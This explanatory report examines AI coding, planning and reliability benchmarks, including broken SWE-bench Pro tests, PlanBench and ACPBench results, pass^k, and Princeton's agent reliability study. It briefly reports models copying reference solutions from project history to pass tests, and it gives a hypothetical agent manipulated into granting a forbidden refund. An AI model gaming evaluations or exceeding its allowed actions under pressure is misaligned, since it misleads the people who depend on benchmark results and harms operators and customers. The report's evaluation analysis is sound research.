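In SWE-bench Pro, an agent receives a software project and a description of a change, and has to write code that passes hidden tests. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which it had stopped using partly because of contamination.

A day later, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Many of the hidden tests barely checked the required change. In one task, the agent had to let users register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. Another task had a test that only a wrong solution could pass, because the benchmark's makers had copied the test from a buggy version of the project. The post relies on analyses by the model Claude and gives no overall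 rate of broken tasks, so it is better evidence that such faults exist than of how common they are.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the whole set). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they found 249 broken (34.1%). Nobody examined the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true share could be higher.

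OpenAI sorts the faults into four types:

- Tests that are too strict reject working code because it differs from the original in some detail.
- Underspecified descriptions leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce.
- Tests with low coverage let incomplete solutions pass.
- Misleading descriptions point the agent towards the wrong behaviour.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the task description called for one space but the hidden test accepted only two spaces.

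The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score only 72.6%. A score of 80.3% must then include passes on broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the set. Low-coverage tests can't explain all of these passes, because the agent-assisted review found such tests in only 4.1% of tasks. The engineers' figures leave a similar gap, with passes on broken tasks making up at least 14.4% of the set and low-coverage tests affecting only 9.4%. Models must therefore have passed some tasks whose tests were too strict or whose descriptions were incomplete or misleading. They may have matched the expected details by chance, or they may have seen the original solution. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had found that some models copied the solution from the project's history.

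OpenAI had a commercial interest in this result. According to The Decoder, its coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored only 31 points on SWE-bench Pro in Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. But the LessWrong audit had found similar faults months earlier, and Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test in June. When Artificial Analysis replaced it with DeepSWE, Codex rose from 65 to 76 points in the overall index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. DeepSWE has different tasks as well as different graders, so the change in ranking can't be attributed to faulty grading alone.

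## Planning and the tests that require it

A test can be graded soundly without being relevant to planning. Whether BBH and BBEH require planning depends on how the word is defined, and planning researchers define it more strictly than most people do.

### States, actions and goals

Researchers in automated planning, one of the oldest branches of AI research, describe a problem in terms of states and actions. A state is the list of facts that hold at one moment, such as "block B is on the table". An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the action is possible, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false. In *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023), for example, the precondition for putting down a block is that the hand is holding it. The effects are that the block is on the table with nothing on top of it and the hand is empty.

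If an agent takes action a in state s, the next state t is

t = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

Here del(a) is the set of facts that the action makes false, and add(a) is the set that it makes true. All other facts stay the same.

A planning problem consists of an initial state, the available actions and a goal, which is a list of facts that must hold at the end. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of actions that leads to a state satisfying the goal, where each action's preconditions hold when it is taken. A validator program can check a plan by applying the actions one by one, so the grader needs no answer key. Finding a plan is much harder than checking one, because the number of possible sequences can grow exponentially with their length. Finding the best plan by some measure, such as the number of actions (optimal planning), is harder still than finding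 any valid plan (satisficing planning).

This classical form of planning assumes that the solver knows the initial state and that every action has a single, predictable result, so the solver can write out the whole plan in advance. These assumptions rarely hold for an agent. The airline agent in Tau2, for example, doesn't know what a reservation contains until it looks it up, so it has to take a few steps, read the results and revise its plan. A test in an environment includes noticing that something has gone wrong, which a test of planning in advance leaves out. However, an agent may pass a test in an environment by trial and error, without looking ahead.

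### Similar tasks that involve no planning

In a tracking task, the item supplies the actions and the model applies the formula above to each one in turn. In a deduction task, the facts don't change, and the model works out what else must be true. A scheduling task usually requires constraint satisfaction, which means finding values that meet several conditions at once, such as an hour that is free in three calendars.

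*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that Google's Natural Plan benchmark is closer to constraint satisfaction than to planning. Its tasks are to schedule meetings, visit friends who are free at certain times and arrange trips. The distinction is less clear for the trips, because the model has to order the cities so that a direct flight connects each one to the next, and the flight works much like a precondition.

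By these distinctions, the tasks in BBH and BBEH that come nearest to planning still fall short of it:

| Task | What the item supplies | What the model has to find | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate (BBH) | every step and turn | where the walker ends up | tracking |
| Shuffled Objects (BBH and BBEH) | every swap | who has what at the end | tracking |
| Temporal Sequences (BBH) | one person's schedule | when that person was free | deduction |
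| Temporal Sequences (BBEH) | several calendars and further conditions | a suitable meeting time | constraint satisfaction |
| Spatial Reasoning (BBEH) | every move and some of the objects seen on the way | the object at the final position | tracking and deduction |

The BBEH versions are harder mostly because they demand more memory and inference. In one Shuffled Objects item, dancers keep trading partners. The text names some of the trades, for example "Action 1", and later gives only the name when a trade repeats. In a Spatial Reasoning item, a walker jumps to an unidentified point on a map, and the model has to work out which point from the objects the walker sees afterwards. The model doesn't choose any of the moves in either item.

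Kazemi and colleagues list 23 reasoning skills that BBH requires or that they wanted to add in BBEH, and planning is not among them. They do mention planning as one of the areas where OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, gains most over GPT-4o. The task that best fits this remark is Temporal Sequences, where o3-mini scores 68.5% and GPT-4o scores zero, but they classify it under temporal understanding and constraint satisfaction.

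A model can reasonably be said to plan when it decides how to attack a problem, for instance which two calendars to compare first. But a false start in such a problem only takes extra time, and the grader checks only the final answer, so the score doesn't show how well the model chose its steps. The original BIG-bench has at least one item type that comes closer to testing planning, the chess positions in which the model has to find the winning move. The model does choose an action to reach a goal there, but it only has to plan one move.

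Planning depends on keeping track of what actions change. Kokel and colleagues cite early models' poor results on BBH's shuffled objects task as a sign that those models could not reason well about the consequences of actions. But a good result on the task wouldn't show that a model can plan.

Kokel and colleagues also turned the shuffling task into a planning domain called Swap, in which eight people each hold one item and can trade. The goal is for certain people to end up with certain items, so a solver now has to decide who should trade with whom.

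### A navigation item and a Blocksworld problem

Blocksworld is the standard small example in planning research. A hand moves blocks one at a time and can only lift a block with nothing on top. With three blocks, A, B and C, there are 13 possible arrangements when the hand is empty: six towers of three, six with one block on another and the third on the table, and one with all three on the table. Including the states in which the hand holds a block, there are 22.

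Suppose block C is on block A, and block B stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The table below shows a solution alongside a BBH-style navigation item in which a walker starts facing north.

| Step | Navigation: move supplied | Walker's position | Blocksworld: action chosen | Resulting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 steps forward | 3 north | lift C off A | C in hand, A and B on table |
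| 2 | turn right | 3 north | put down C | all three on table |
| 3 | 2 steps forward | 3 north, 2 east | pick up B | B in hand, A and C on table |
| 4 | turn right | 3 north, 2 east | place B on C | B on C, A on table |
| 5 | 3 steps forward | 2 east | pick up A | A in hand, B on C |
| 6 | turn right | 2 east | place A on B | A on B, B on C |

The second and third columns contain the entire problem in the navigation item. The model reads the moves and updates the position, and the answer is two steps east of the start.

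In the Blocksworld problem, the model has to supply the action column itself. At the start it can lift C or pick up B. Placing B on C meets part of the goal but buries A at the bottom of a tower, so the model will have to undo the move. Putting A on B too early is also a mistake, because B then can't move onto C. From this starting position there are 142 sequences of six legal actions, and only one reaches the goal.

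Changing the information an item supplies can change which ability it tests. If the text listed the six block moves and the model had to name the block on top, the item would test tracking. If the walker had a destination and a map with walls, and the model had to give the directions, the item would test planning.

### PlanBench

Valmeekam and colleagues created PlanBench in 2023 because they thought people were drawing conclusions about planning from the wrong tests. In their view, the tasks in several benchmarks, including BIG-bench and GSM8K, need only shallow reasoning and give no insight into planning. They also object to tests based on everyday tasks, where a model may simply recall how people usually do something.

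PlanBench starts with two domains from the International Planning Competition: Blocksworld, with 600 problems, and Logistics, with 285, in which trucks and planes deliver packages. A program generates each problem in a formal language called PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), and templates turn it into plain English. PlanBench then translates the model's answer back into the formal language, and a validator checks the plan.

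In one printed example, GPT-4 has to put an orange block on a red one. Its plan unnecessarily moves the red block to the table first, taking six actions instead of the four in the reference plan. The validator accepts the plan because it works. A grader that compared it word for word with the reference plan would have marked it wrong.

There are eight types of test, of which only plan generation and cost-optimal planning are planning in the full sense. These are the results on Blocksworld from 2023:

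| Test | GPT-4 | InstructGPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Generate a valid plan | 34.3% | 6.8% |
| Generate the cheapest plan | 33% | 5.8% |
| Check a plan and explain any fault | 58.6% | 12% |
| Predict the state after a plan | 31.8% | 0.6% |
| Replan after an unexpected change | 48.1% | 6.6% |
| Extend a general pattern to a new problem | 28.2% | 9.8% |
| Reuse part of an earlier plan | 65.3% | 17% |
| Recognise the same goal in another form (three versions) | 58–87% | 60.5–77.8% |

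GPT-4 did best on the tests in the last two rows, where the prompt already contained a plan that it could copy in whole or in part. That fits the view that early models relied heavily on patterns in the prompt. GPT-4 scored higher on replanning than on plan generation, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the replanning problems start with part of the original plan already carried out.

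The replanning test also doesn't measure whether a model can notice that something has changed, which an agent would have to do before replanning. The prompt describes the change, for instance that the block that was in the hand is now on top of another block.

Valmeekam and colleagues also replaced the names of objects, actions and facts in both domains with misleading words or random strings. A conventional planning program uses only the rules, so the new names do not affect it. A model that relies on training text about blocks and trucks should do worse.

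### Results from 2025 and 2026

The 2023 scores are now mainly of historical interest. La Malfa and colleagues tested newer models on four PlanBench tasks, two of them disguised. Without tools, Gemini 3 Flash scored between 96.8% and 99.2% on all four, including 97.0% on disguised Blocksworld. GPT-5.4 scored between 7.3% and 49.3%.

The low scores for GPT-5.4 are odd, since the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on the same tasks. Something about the set-up, such as how much the model reasoned before answering, may have lowered its scores. When La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5.4 translate each problem into PDDL and pass it to a planning program, it scored 90% on one task and 100% on the other three. An agent with access to such a program might therefore plan far better than the model alone.

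These figures are also less exact than they look. Each task had only 50 problems, and GPT-5-mini graded each answer by comparing it with a reference plan. Regrading the same GPT-5.4 answers changed the success rate by an average of 6.8 points across the PlanBench and Natural Plan tasks. This method may also reject a valid plan that differs from the reference, an error PlanBench's validator was meant to prevent.

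Another problem with Natural Plan is that a model could lose most of its trip planning points because of how it counts travel days. GPT-5.4 scored 5.3% on this task and Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.4%. When La Malfa and colleagues investigated the low scores, they found that the answer key counts a travel day as a day in both cities, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only in the city of departure.

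AIMS, a Stanford lab, still lists PlanBench as unsaturated in its *PlanBench* database of published results, which covers 42 subjects. But Gemini 3 Flash's scores suggest that the strongest models have little room left to improve on the benchmark.

The most careful recent results come from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 actions, whereas the new ones have up to 477 blocks and can need more than a thousand actions. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a validator checked every plan. For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran three conventional planning programs with a limit of 30 minutes per problem.

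| Solver | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planning program) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead comes from two domains, Childsnack (making sandwiches for children with allergies) and Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts). Corrêa and colleagues note that models do especially well in domains like these, where actions follow repetitive patterns. On the other six domains combined, Gemini 3.1 Pro solves 156 problems, while the three planning programs solve 158, 171 and 181. It does worst relative to them on Rovers, where several vehicles have to share the work of exploring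 a planet. It solves 16 of the 45 problems there, and the programs solve 28 to 34.

The programs also run on a single processor core and often finish within seconds, while the models need clusters of specialised chips.

### ACPBench and the component skills

Kokel and colleagues take a different approach from PlanBench's. They point out that an agent may reach a goal without being able to plan, so success alone isn't proof. ACPBench therefore tests seven skills that planning depends on, across 13 domains:

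- Applicability: whether an action is possible in a given state.
- Progression: what an action changes.
- Reachability: whether a fact can ever become true from here.
- Action reachability: whether an action can ever become possible.
- Validation: whether a sequence of actions is a valid plan.
- Justification: whether a plan still works without a certain action.
- Landmarks: which facts must become true at some point in every plan.

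The last skill helps a solver break a long task into parts. In the three-block example, C has to be on the table at some point in every plan, so a solver can aim for that first.

In 2024, GPT-4o scored 78.4% on the multiple-choice questions and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 87.3%. Both did worst on validation, with 52.5% and 63.1%. On yes-or-no questions about the same skills, o1-preview brought no notable improvement, so its gain on the multiple-choice questions is weak evidence of better planning.

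The multiple-choice format also made the test easier, because a model could compare the options instead of producing an answer. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel et al., 2026) removed the options and used validators to check open answers. With a few exceptions, models scored below 65%, and they could not reliably identify which actions a state allows.

That is hard to reconcile with the results of Corrêa and colleagues, since every action in a valid 200-step plan must be possible when it is taken. The two sets of results may come from different generations of models, and the tasks also differ. To continue a plan, a solver needs to find only one suitable action at each step, while identifying every action that a state allows requires it to consider every object and rule. A model could therefore be good at continuing plans but still make mistakes when identifying all the possible actions.

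*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses ACPBench Hard to test whether planning is a single ability. The benchmark has eight tasks with 130 items each, and models answer directly, after step-by-step reasoning, or as agents that can use files to record the states they have explored. The paper reports evidence for two distinct planning abilities. If that holds up, a single planning score could hide differences between them.

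None of these planning tests includes a human baseline, and they usually compare models with a planning program. They can therefore show that one model plans better than another, but not that it plans better than a person. Interactive puzzles such as ARC-AGI-3 have human results, but players have to discover the rules as they go, so the score reflects exploration as well as planning.

### Whether reasoning models plan

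Until about 2024, most researchers who tested whether language models could plan concluded that they could not do so reliably. They argued that models match patterns in text and that prompting them to reason step by step doesn't change this. Corrêa and colleagues think this conclusion no longer holds for the newest models, and they designed their study to meet the usual objections. They used new problems, so the models can't have memorised the answers, and a validator to rule out plans that merely sound plausible.

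The disguised problems test a more specific objection, that models rely on what they know about blocks and trucks from their training text instead of reasoning from the rules. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems when the names were disguised, so it relies partly on their meaning. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the disguise, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, which it identified from its structure. But it solved seven fewer problems in those four domains and seven fewer in the other four, so recognition doesn't explain why it did so well.

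A harder objection is that a model can solve many of these problems with a known recipe. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved every block to the table and then built the towers from the bottom up. This always works, and it solves the three-block example above without comparing alternatives. The model has to keep track of hundreds of blocks, which is difficult, but it doesn't have to search.

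The same applies to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper, reported that reasoning models failed on larger versions of it. La Malfa and colleagues dispute this, reporting a 73% success rate for GPT-5-mini on its own and noting that the earlier paper gave results only for Claude models. But a short, well-known procedure solves the puzzle for any number of disks, and the shortest solution roughly doubles in length with each added disk, reaching 127 moves for seven. Success or failure may therefore depend more on carrying out a long procedure accurately than on planning.

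Problems in which a wrong move can't be undone are more informative. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner may be stuck there. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, compared with 17 to 22 for the planning programs. In Floortile, robots paint a grid and can't cross the tiles they have painted, so they can also trap themselves. The model solved 25 Floortile problems, more than any of the programs, but only 18 when the names were disguised. It can evidently look ahead to some extent, but these two domains don't suggest that it does so consistently better than the planning programs.

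Optimal planning would be another good test, because moving every block to the table first often takes more moves than necessary. Corrêa and colleagues did not test it, but they expect conventional programs to keep a decisive advantage in optimal planning.

As long as the plan works, it may not matter to someone choosing an agent whether the model searches or applies a recipe. The difference matters when the agent meets a kind of problem it has no recipe for. The results on unrecognised domains are encouraging on this point, but even those domains have fully stated rules and a known initial state.

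### Searching for missing information in GSM-Agent

An agent often has to plan without knowing all the relevant facts. *GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measures how much harder this makes a task whose reasoning is easy. The researchers took school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and separated each question from the facts needed to answer it. A language model turned each fact into a longer document, such as a receipt or a stock list, and the researchers put all the documents into one database. The full version has 7,323 problems and 32,315 documents.

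The agent sees only the question, such as how much more Kelly paid than Becky in May 1990. To answer it, the agent needs six documents covering the two women's purchases, prices and discounts. A search returns the five most relevant documents, and the agent can request more pages of results. It has to decide what to search for and when it has found enough to answer.

The researchers kept only problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve when it had all the right documents. They tested 12 models on samples of 100 problems. These are the results for five of them:

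| Model | Correct answers | Average searches | Found all documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68.5% | 13.3 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 10.0 | 52% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.0% | 7.4 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3% | 2.9 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.4% | 0.9 | 8% |

When the models had to find the facts themselves instead of receiving all the information in the prompt, GPT-5's score fell by roughly 33 percentage points and DeepSeek-V3's by up to 80. Both must therefore have started close to 100%. Their scores were almost the same on the static version but ended up 47 points apart on the version that required them to find the facts.

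The loss doesn't measure only planning, however. At least one model solved 88% of the problems, and some of the remaining 12% may be faulty, so the 33-point loss may overstate GPT-5's difficulty. GPT-5 also solved more problems than it found all the documents for, so it must have inferred or guessed the missing information in some cases.

Part of an agent's score on this test also reflects the harness, including its search software. With the weakest version of the component that matches searches to documents, o3 fell from 68% to 56% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 38% to 23%, although Zhu and colleagues describe the effect of changing this component as marginal. Database size also affects scores. Grok-4 rose from 53% to 69% when the database held one-sixteenth of the problems and their documents.

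Models that searched more tended to do better, but telling a model to continue did not reliably help. Kimi K2 went from 5 searches to 25 and gained less than three points. How the agent used its searches seems to matter more. The researchers grouped the documents by topic and found that the more accurate models more often returned to a topic they had left. In the Kelly and Becky problem, o3 searched for a "pay ledger", missed the discount record and moved on. Two searches later, it tried the same topic in different words and found the record.

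Revising an approach after a failed attempt may be part of what separates strong agents from weak ones, but the evidence isn't proof, because stronger models may both revise and succeed more often. A tool that encouraged Qwen3-235B to revisit earlier topics raised its accuracy from 19% to 46%. A tool that encouraged new searches raised it to 42%, so most of the gain from the first tool may have come from searching more actively.

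### How errors compound over many steps

Even an agent that usually chooses well can fail on a long task. If each step succeeds with probability p, and a single error ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. For p = 0.99 and n = 100, this is about 37%.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |

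A saturated test can hide differences that matter for agents, partly because errors compound over many steps. Most BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) items take only a few steps. On a five-step item, models with 99% and 99.9% accuracy per step would score 95% and 99.5%, a gap that a reader might mistake for noise. On a 100-step task, the first model would finish 37% of the time and the second 90%.

The formula fits best when a model has to write out a complete plan, because the validator rejects the whole plan if one action is impossible. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator problem. A model would need a success rate of about 99.96% per step to have a 50% chance of producing a valid plan that long. GPT-5 may not have got every step right the first time, though, because a model can correct mistakes in its reasoning before it gives the final plan.

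An agent in an environment can make a mistake, see the result and repair it. Suppose it makes an error with probability e at each step and recovers from a share r of those errors. Its chance of success is then

(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step (e = 0.01) and never repairs its errors, it completes a 100-step task (n = 100) 37% of the time. If it repairs half of its errors, it succeeds 61% of the time, and if it repairs nine in ten, 90%. Better recovery can therefore improve success on a long task as much as a tenfold reduction in errors. The true benefit is somewhat smaller because repairs take extra steps, which can also go wrong.

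How much an agent can recover from a mistake depends partly on the task. Every move in Blocksworld is reversible, so a mistake only delays the agent. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) uses Blocksworld to train models to correct wrong moves, with 9,132 problems whose plans range from 3 to 39 actions. But an agent that pushes a Sokoban box into a corner or cancels a customer's non-refundable ticket may be unable to undo the mistake.

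Whether an agent finishes a task also depends on whether it responds to evidence of failure. Kokel and colleagues cite an earlier study of travel planning in which GPT-4 Turbo got stuck repeating an impossible action in more than 30% of its failed plans, even after the environment had reported that it was invalid. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but these aren't, since one misunderstanding causes the next failure. An agent's accuracy on single steps is therefore a poor guide to how often it will finish the task.

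## Robustness and repeated success

An agent that completes a task once may fail the same task on another attempt. It may also fail because a customer words the request differently or because a database is slow to respond. Researchers call an agent robust if it copes with any of these situations, but each one requires a separate ability and needs a separate test.

### Four kinds of robustness

The table shows how an airline agent could fail at each kind of robustness. The first three examples are based on *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of the subject so far.

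| What changes | Example of a failure | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent grants a refund on one run and refuses it on the next | Repeat the task |
| Wording or irrelevant details | It books the right flight for "Friday morning" but not for "Friday AM" | Reword the request |
| Tools or environment | The flight search times out, and the agent tells the customer there are no flights | Make tools fail or change their output |
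| Someone tries to trick it | A caller falsely claims to be a manager and gets a forbidden refund | Have a person or model attack it |

A single accuracy figure from a static benchmark doesn't measure robustness or repeated success. A model that scores 87% on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) has usually answered each question once, in one wording. It might get the same 87% of questions right every time, or it might have an 87% chance of getting each question right.

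Researchers could extend a static benchmark to cover the first two kinds by repeating and rewording its questions. They could also plant misleading claims in the text to test one form of manipulation. But BBH items have no tools, so testing the third kind requires an environment where tools can fail. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a 2026 review, adds that researchers should test how well systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory can recover.

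### The definitions of pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe success over k independent attempts at the same task. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is pass^k. If an agent solves a task with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

A benchmark's score is the average of these values over its tasks.

The first measure suits work in which someone can easily check several attempts and keep a good one, such as writing code to pass a set of tests. The second suits customer service, where the agent gets only one attempt with each customer and a wrong refund may be hard to reverse.

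Suppose agent A always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, while agent B has an 80% chance of solving any task.

| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 80% | over 99.9% | 17% |

B's pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. The two agents have the same average success rate, but B is far better if someone can pick out the successful attempts, and A is far better if every attempt must succeed. A's user can also learn which tasks A fails and give them to a person.

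Real agents fall between A and B. For a given average, pass^k is lowest when every task has the same chance of success, and it never exceeds the average. An agent that averages 80% could therefore have a pass^8 from 17% to 80%.

To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

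C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If four of five runs succeed, for example, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.60. Simply squaring the observed 80% would give 0.64, which is too high on average. The formula needs at least k runs of each task, so the usual single run can't give a pass^k for any k above 1.

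### Repeated runs on Tau-bench and its successors

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k together with a benchmark of 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each task, GPT-4 is instructed to play a customer with a given identity, request and set of preferences. The researchers wrote the instructions so that only one final state of the database would be correct. The grader compares the agent's result with that state and checks that the agent's replies contain any information the customer needed.

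In tau-bench, the simulated customer makes the same request in each run but words it differently, so pass^k measures a mixture of repeated success and robustness to wording.

GPT-4o had the best result on the retail tasks, with an average of 61.2%, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If its chance of success had been 61.2% on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it was evidently much better at some tasks than others. It still failed at least once in eight runs on many tasks that it could solve.

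Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed GPT-4o runs and found that mistakes in the customer's instructions caused four of them. In the other 36, GPT-4o most often got a detail wrong, such as the wrong lamp in an exchange. It also broke the shop's rules or completed only part of a request.

Later versions of Tau-bench make the conversations harder. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), Tau2 adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools. The agent therefore has to guide the customer through part of the work. Another extension, τ-trait, gives the simulated customers different personas and adds telecom and telehealth tasks. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, reports pass^k on both τ-trait and the original Tau-bench.

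Newer models are still far from perfect repeated success. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports pass^5 for 18 models on routine business tasks. GPT-5.5 leads with 52%, and several other GPT and Claude models score in the high 40s. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reaches 36% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 33%, and most of the rest score in the teens or lower.

GPT-5.5 must be closer to agent A, solving about half the tasks every time and failing most of the others every time. Its score rises to only about 60% on Toloka's most generous scoring, so requiring five successes instead of one can lower it by at most about eight points. An agent with the same chance of success on every task would need to succeed 88% of the time to reach a pass^5 of 52%. Toloka calls the best agent "roughly a coin flip", which makes it sound more like agent B. Toloka sells data and evaluation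 services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents fall short.

### How Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability

To measure reliability separately from accuracy, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web searches and files, and on 26 airline tasks from Tau-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them.

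Their 12 metrics fall into four groups:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs.
- Robustness: how much accuracy the agent keeps when the wording changes, tools fail or data formats change.
- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the consequences are.

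The overall reliability score is the average of the first three groups. Safety stays separate because an average could hide a rare catastrophe, such as a deleted database.

The metric closest to pass^k is outcome consistency. For a task that the agent solves in a share p of its runs, it is

(2p − 1)².

This equals 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if half the runs succeed. Agent A above would score 1 and agent B would score 0.6², or 0.36. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, includes an agent that succeeds only 16.7% of the time but has an outcome consistency of 0.80. Values for the 15 agents range from 0.55 to 0.87.

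An earlier version of the study used a formula that gave a task zero unless all its runs agreed. In *New Paper*, an essay about that version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan report scores of 30% to 75%. These scores are therefore the share of tasks on which every run had the same outcome. They are easier to interpret than the corrected scores, but they cover an older set of models.

Outcomes varied even though the researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the models where they could. When servers are busy, small differences in how they carry out the arithmetic can change a model's next word, and the agent may then take different actions.

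Agents were more consistent in the kinds of actions they took than in the order they took them. Similarity between runs ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for their sequence. Rabanser and colleagues see this as a sign of limited planning ability. That is only one possible explanation, since a plan may be equally good whether the agent looks up the customer or the flight first. Changes in order do make an agent's work harder to audit.

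Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more.

### Rewording the task

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, is the best-known rewording study on a static benchmark. They turned GSM8K's school arithmetic problems into templates to vary the names and numbers. Every model tested did worse when only the numbers changed. Adding a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

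These results are hard to interpret for three reasons. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, so a lower score may not mean that the model relied on the original wording. A pupil might also assume that a remark in a maths problem is relevant. A drop after rewording can mean that the model had seen the original question in training.

To test agents, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five new versions of each request, with the typos, abbreviations and loose phrasing of real users. Prompt robustness is the accuracy on these versions divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. It ranges from 0.76 to 0.96 in the tracker's overall table. At 0.76, an agent that solves half of the original tasks would solve only 38% of the reworded ones.

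Rewording the tasks hurt agents' performance more on GAIA than on Tau-bench. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an agent on Tau-bench's airline tasks has only a few valid actions, so it tends to choose the right one anyway. An agent that misreads a GAIA question may start the wrong web search and get further off track with each step.

Accuracy is a poor guide to prompt robustness, or how well an agent copes with unusual phrasing. Across the tracker's 15 agents, the correlation between the two is about 0.12. The agent with the highest prompt robustness (0.96) solves 50.3% of the tasks, while the most accurate agent solves 80.0% and has a prompt robustness of 0.90. However, a sample of 15 is too small to rule out a moderate correlation.

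Some of the measured drop may come from the rewordings. One GAIA-style question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. A reworded version printed in the study mentions France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the first two steps. When rewording other questions, GPT-4o could just as easily have left out information and made them harder.

### Tool failures, new formats and different harnesses

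Agents seem to handle technical faults well. In the fault test, 20% of tool calls ran into a problem such as a timeout or server error. Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy, and the worst kept 81%.

The test was milder than a 20% fault rate would imply, because in the published code the test software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The three retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, so 10.5% of faults get past all of them and the agent sees an error on about 2% of its calls. An agent that makes ten calls would have about a 19% chance of seeing any error. The high scores are evidence that agents can deal with an occasional error, but they do not show how agents would cope with a longer outage.

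Most agents also coped with new data formats. In one example, a departure time in the flight database changed from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", and its field got a new name. The agents kept between 82% and 100% of their accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues say they did not test larger changes, such as moving to a new version of a tool or reorganising a database.

The harness is also part of an agent's environment, and changing it can affect the score as much as switching to a new model. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for agents, originally tested Claude Opus 4.5 on it with a harness designed for that benchmark. The same model did far better with Claude Code, although some of the gain came from correcting grading errors. In December 2025, a Princeton researcher announced that CORE-Bench was solved.

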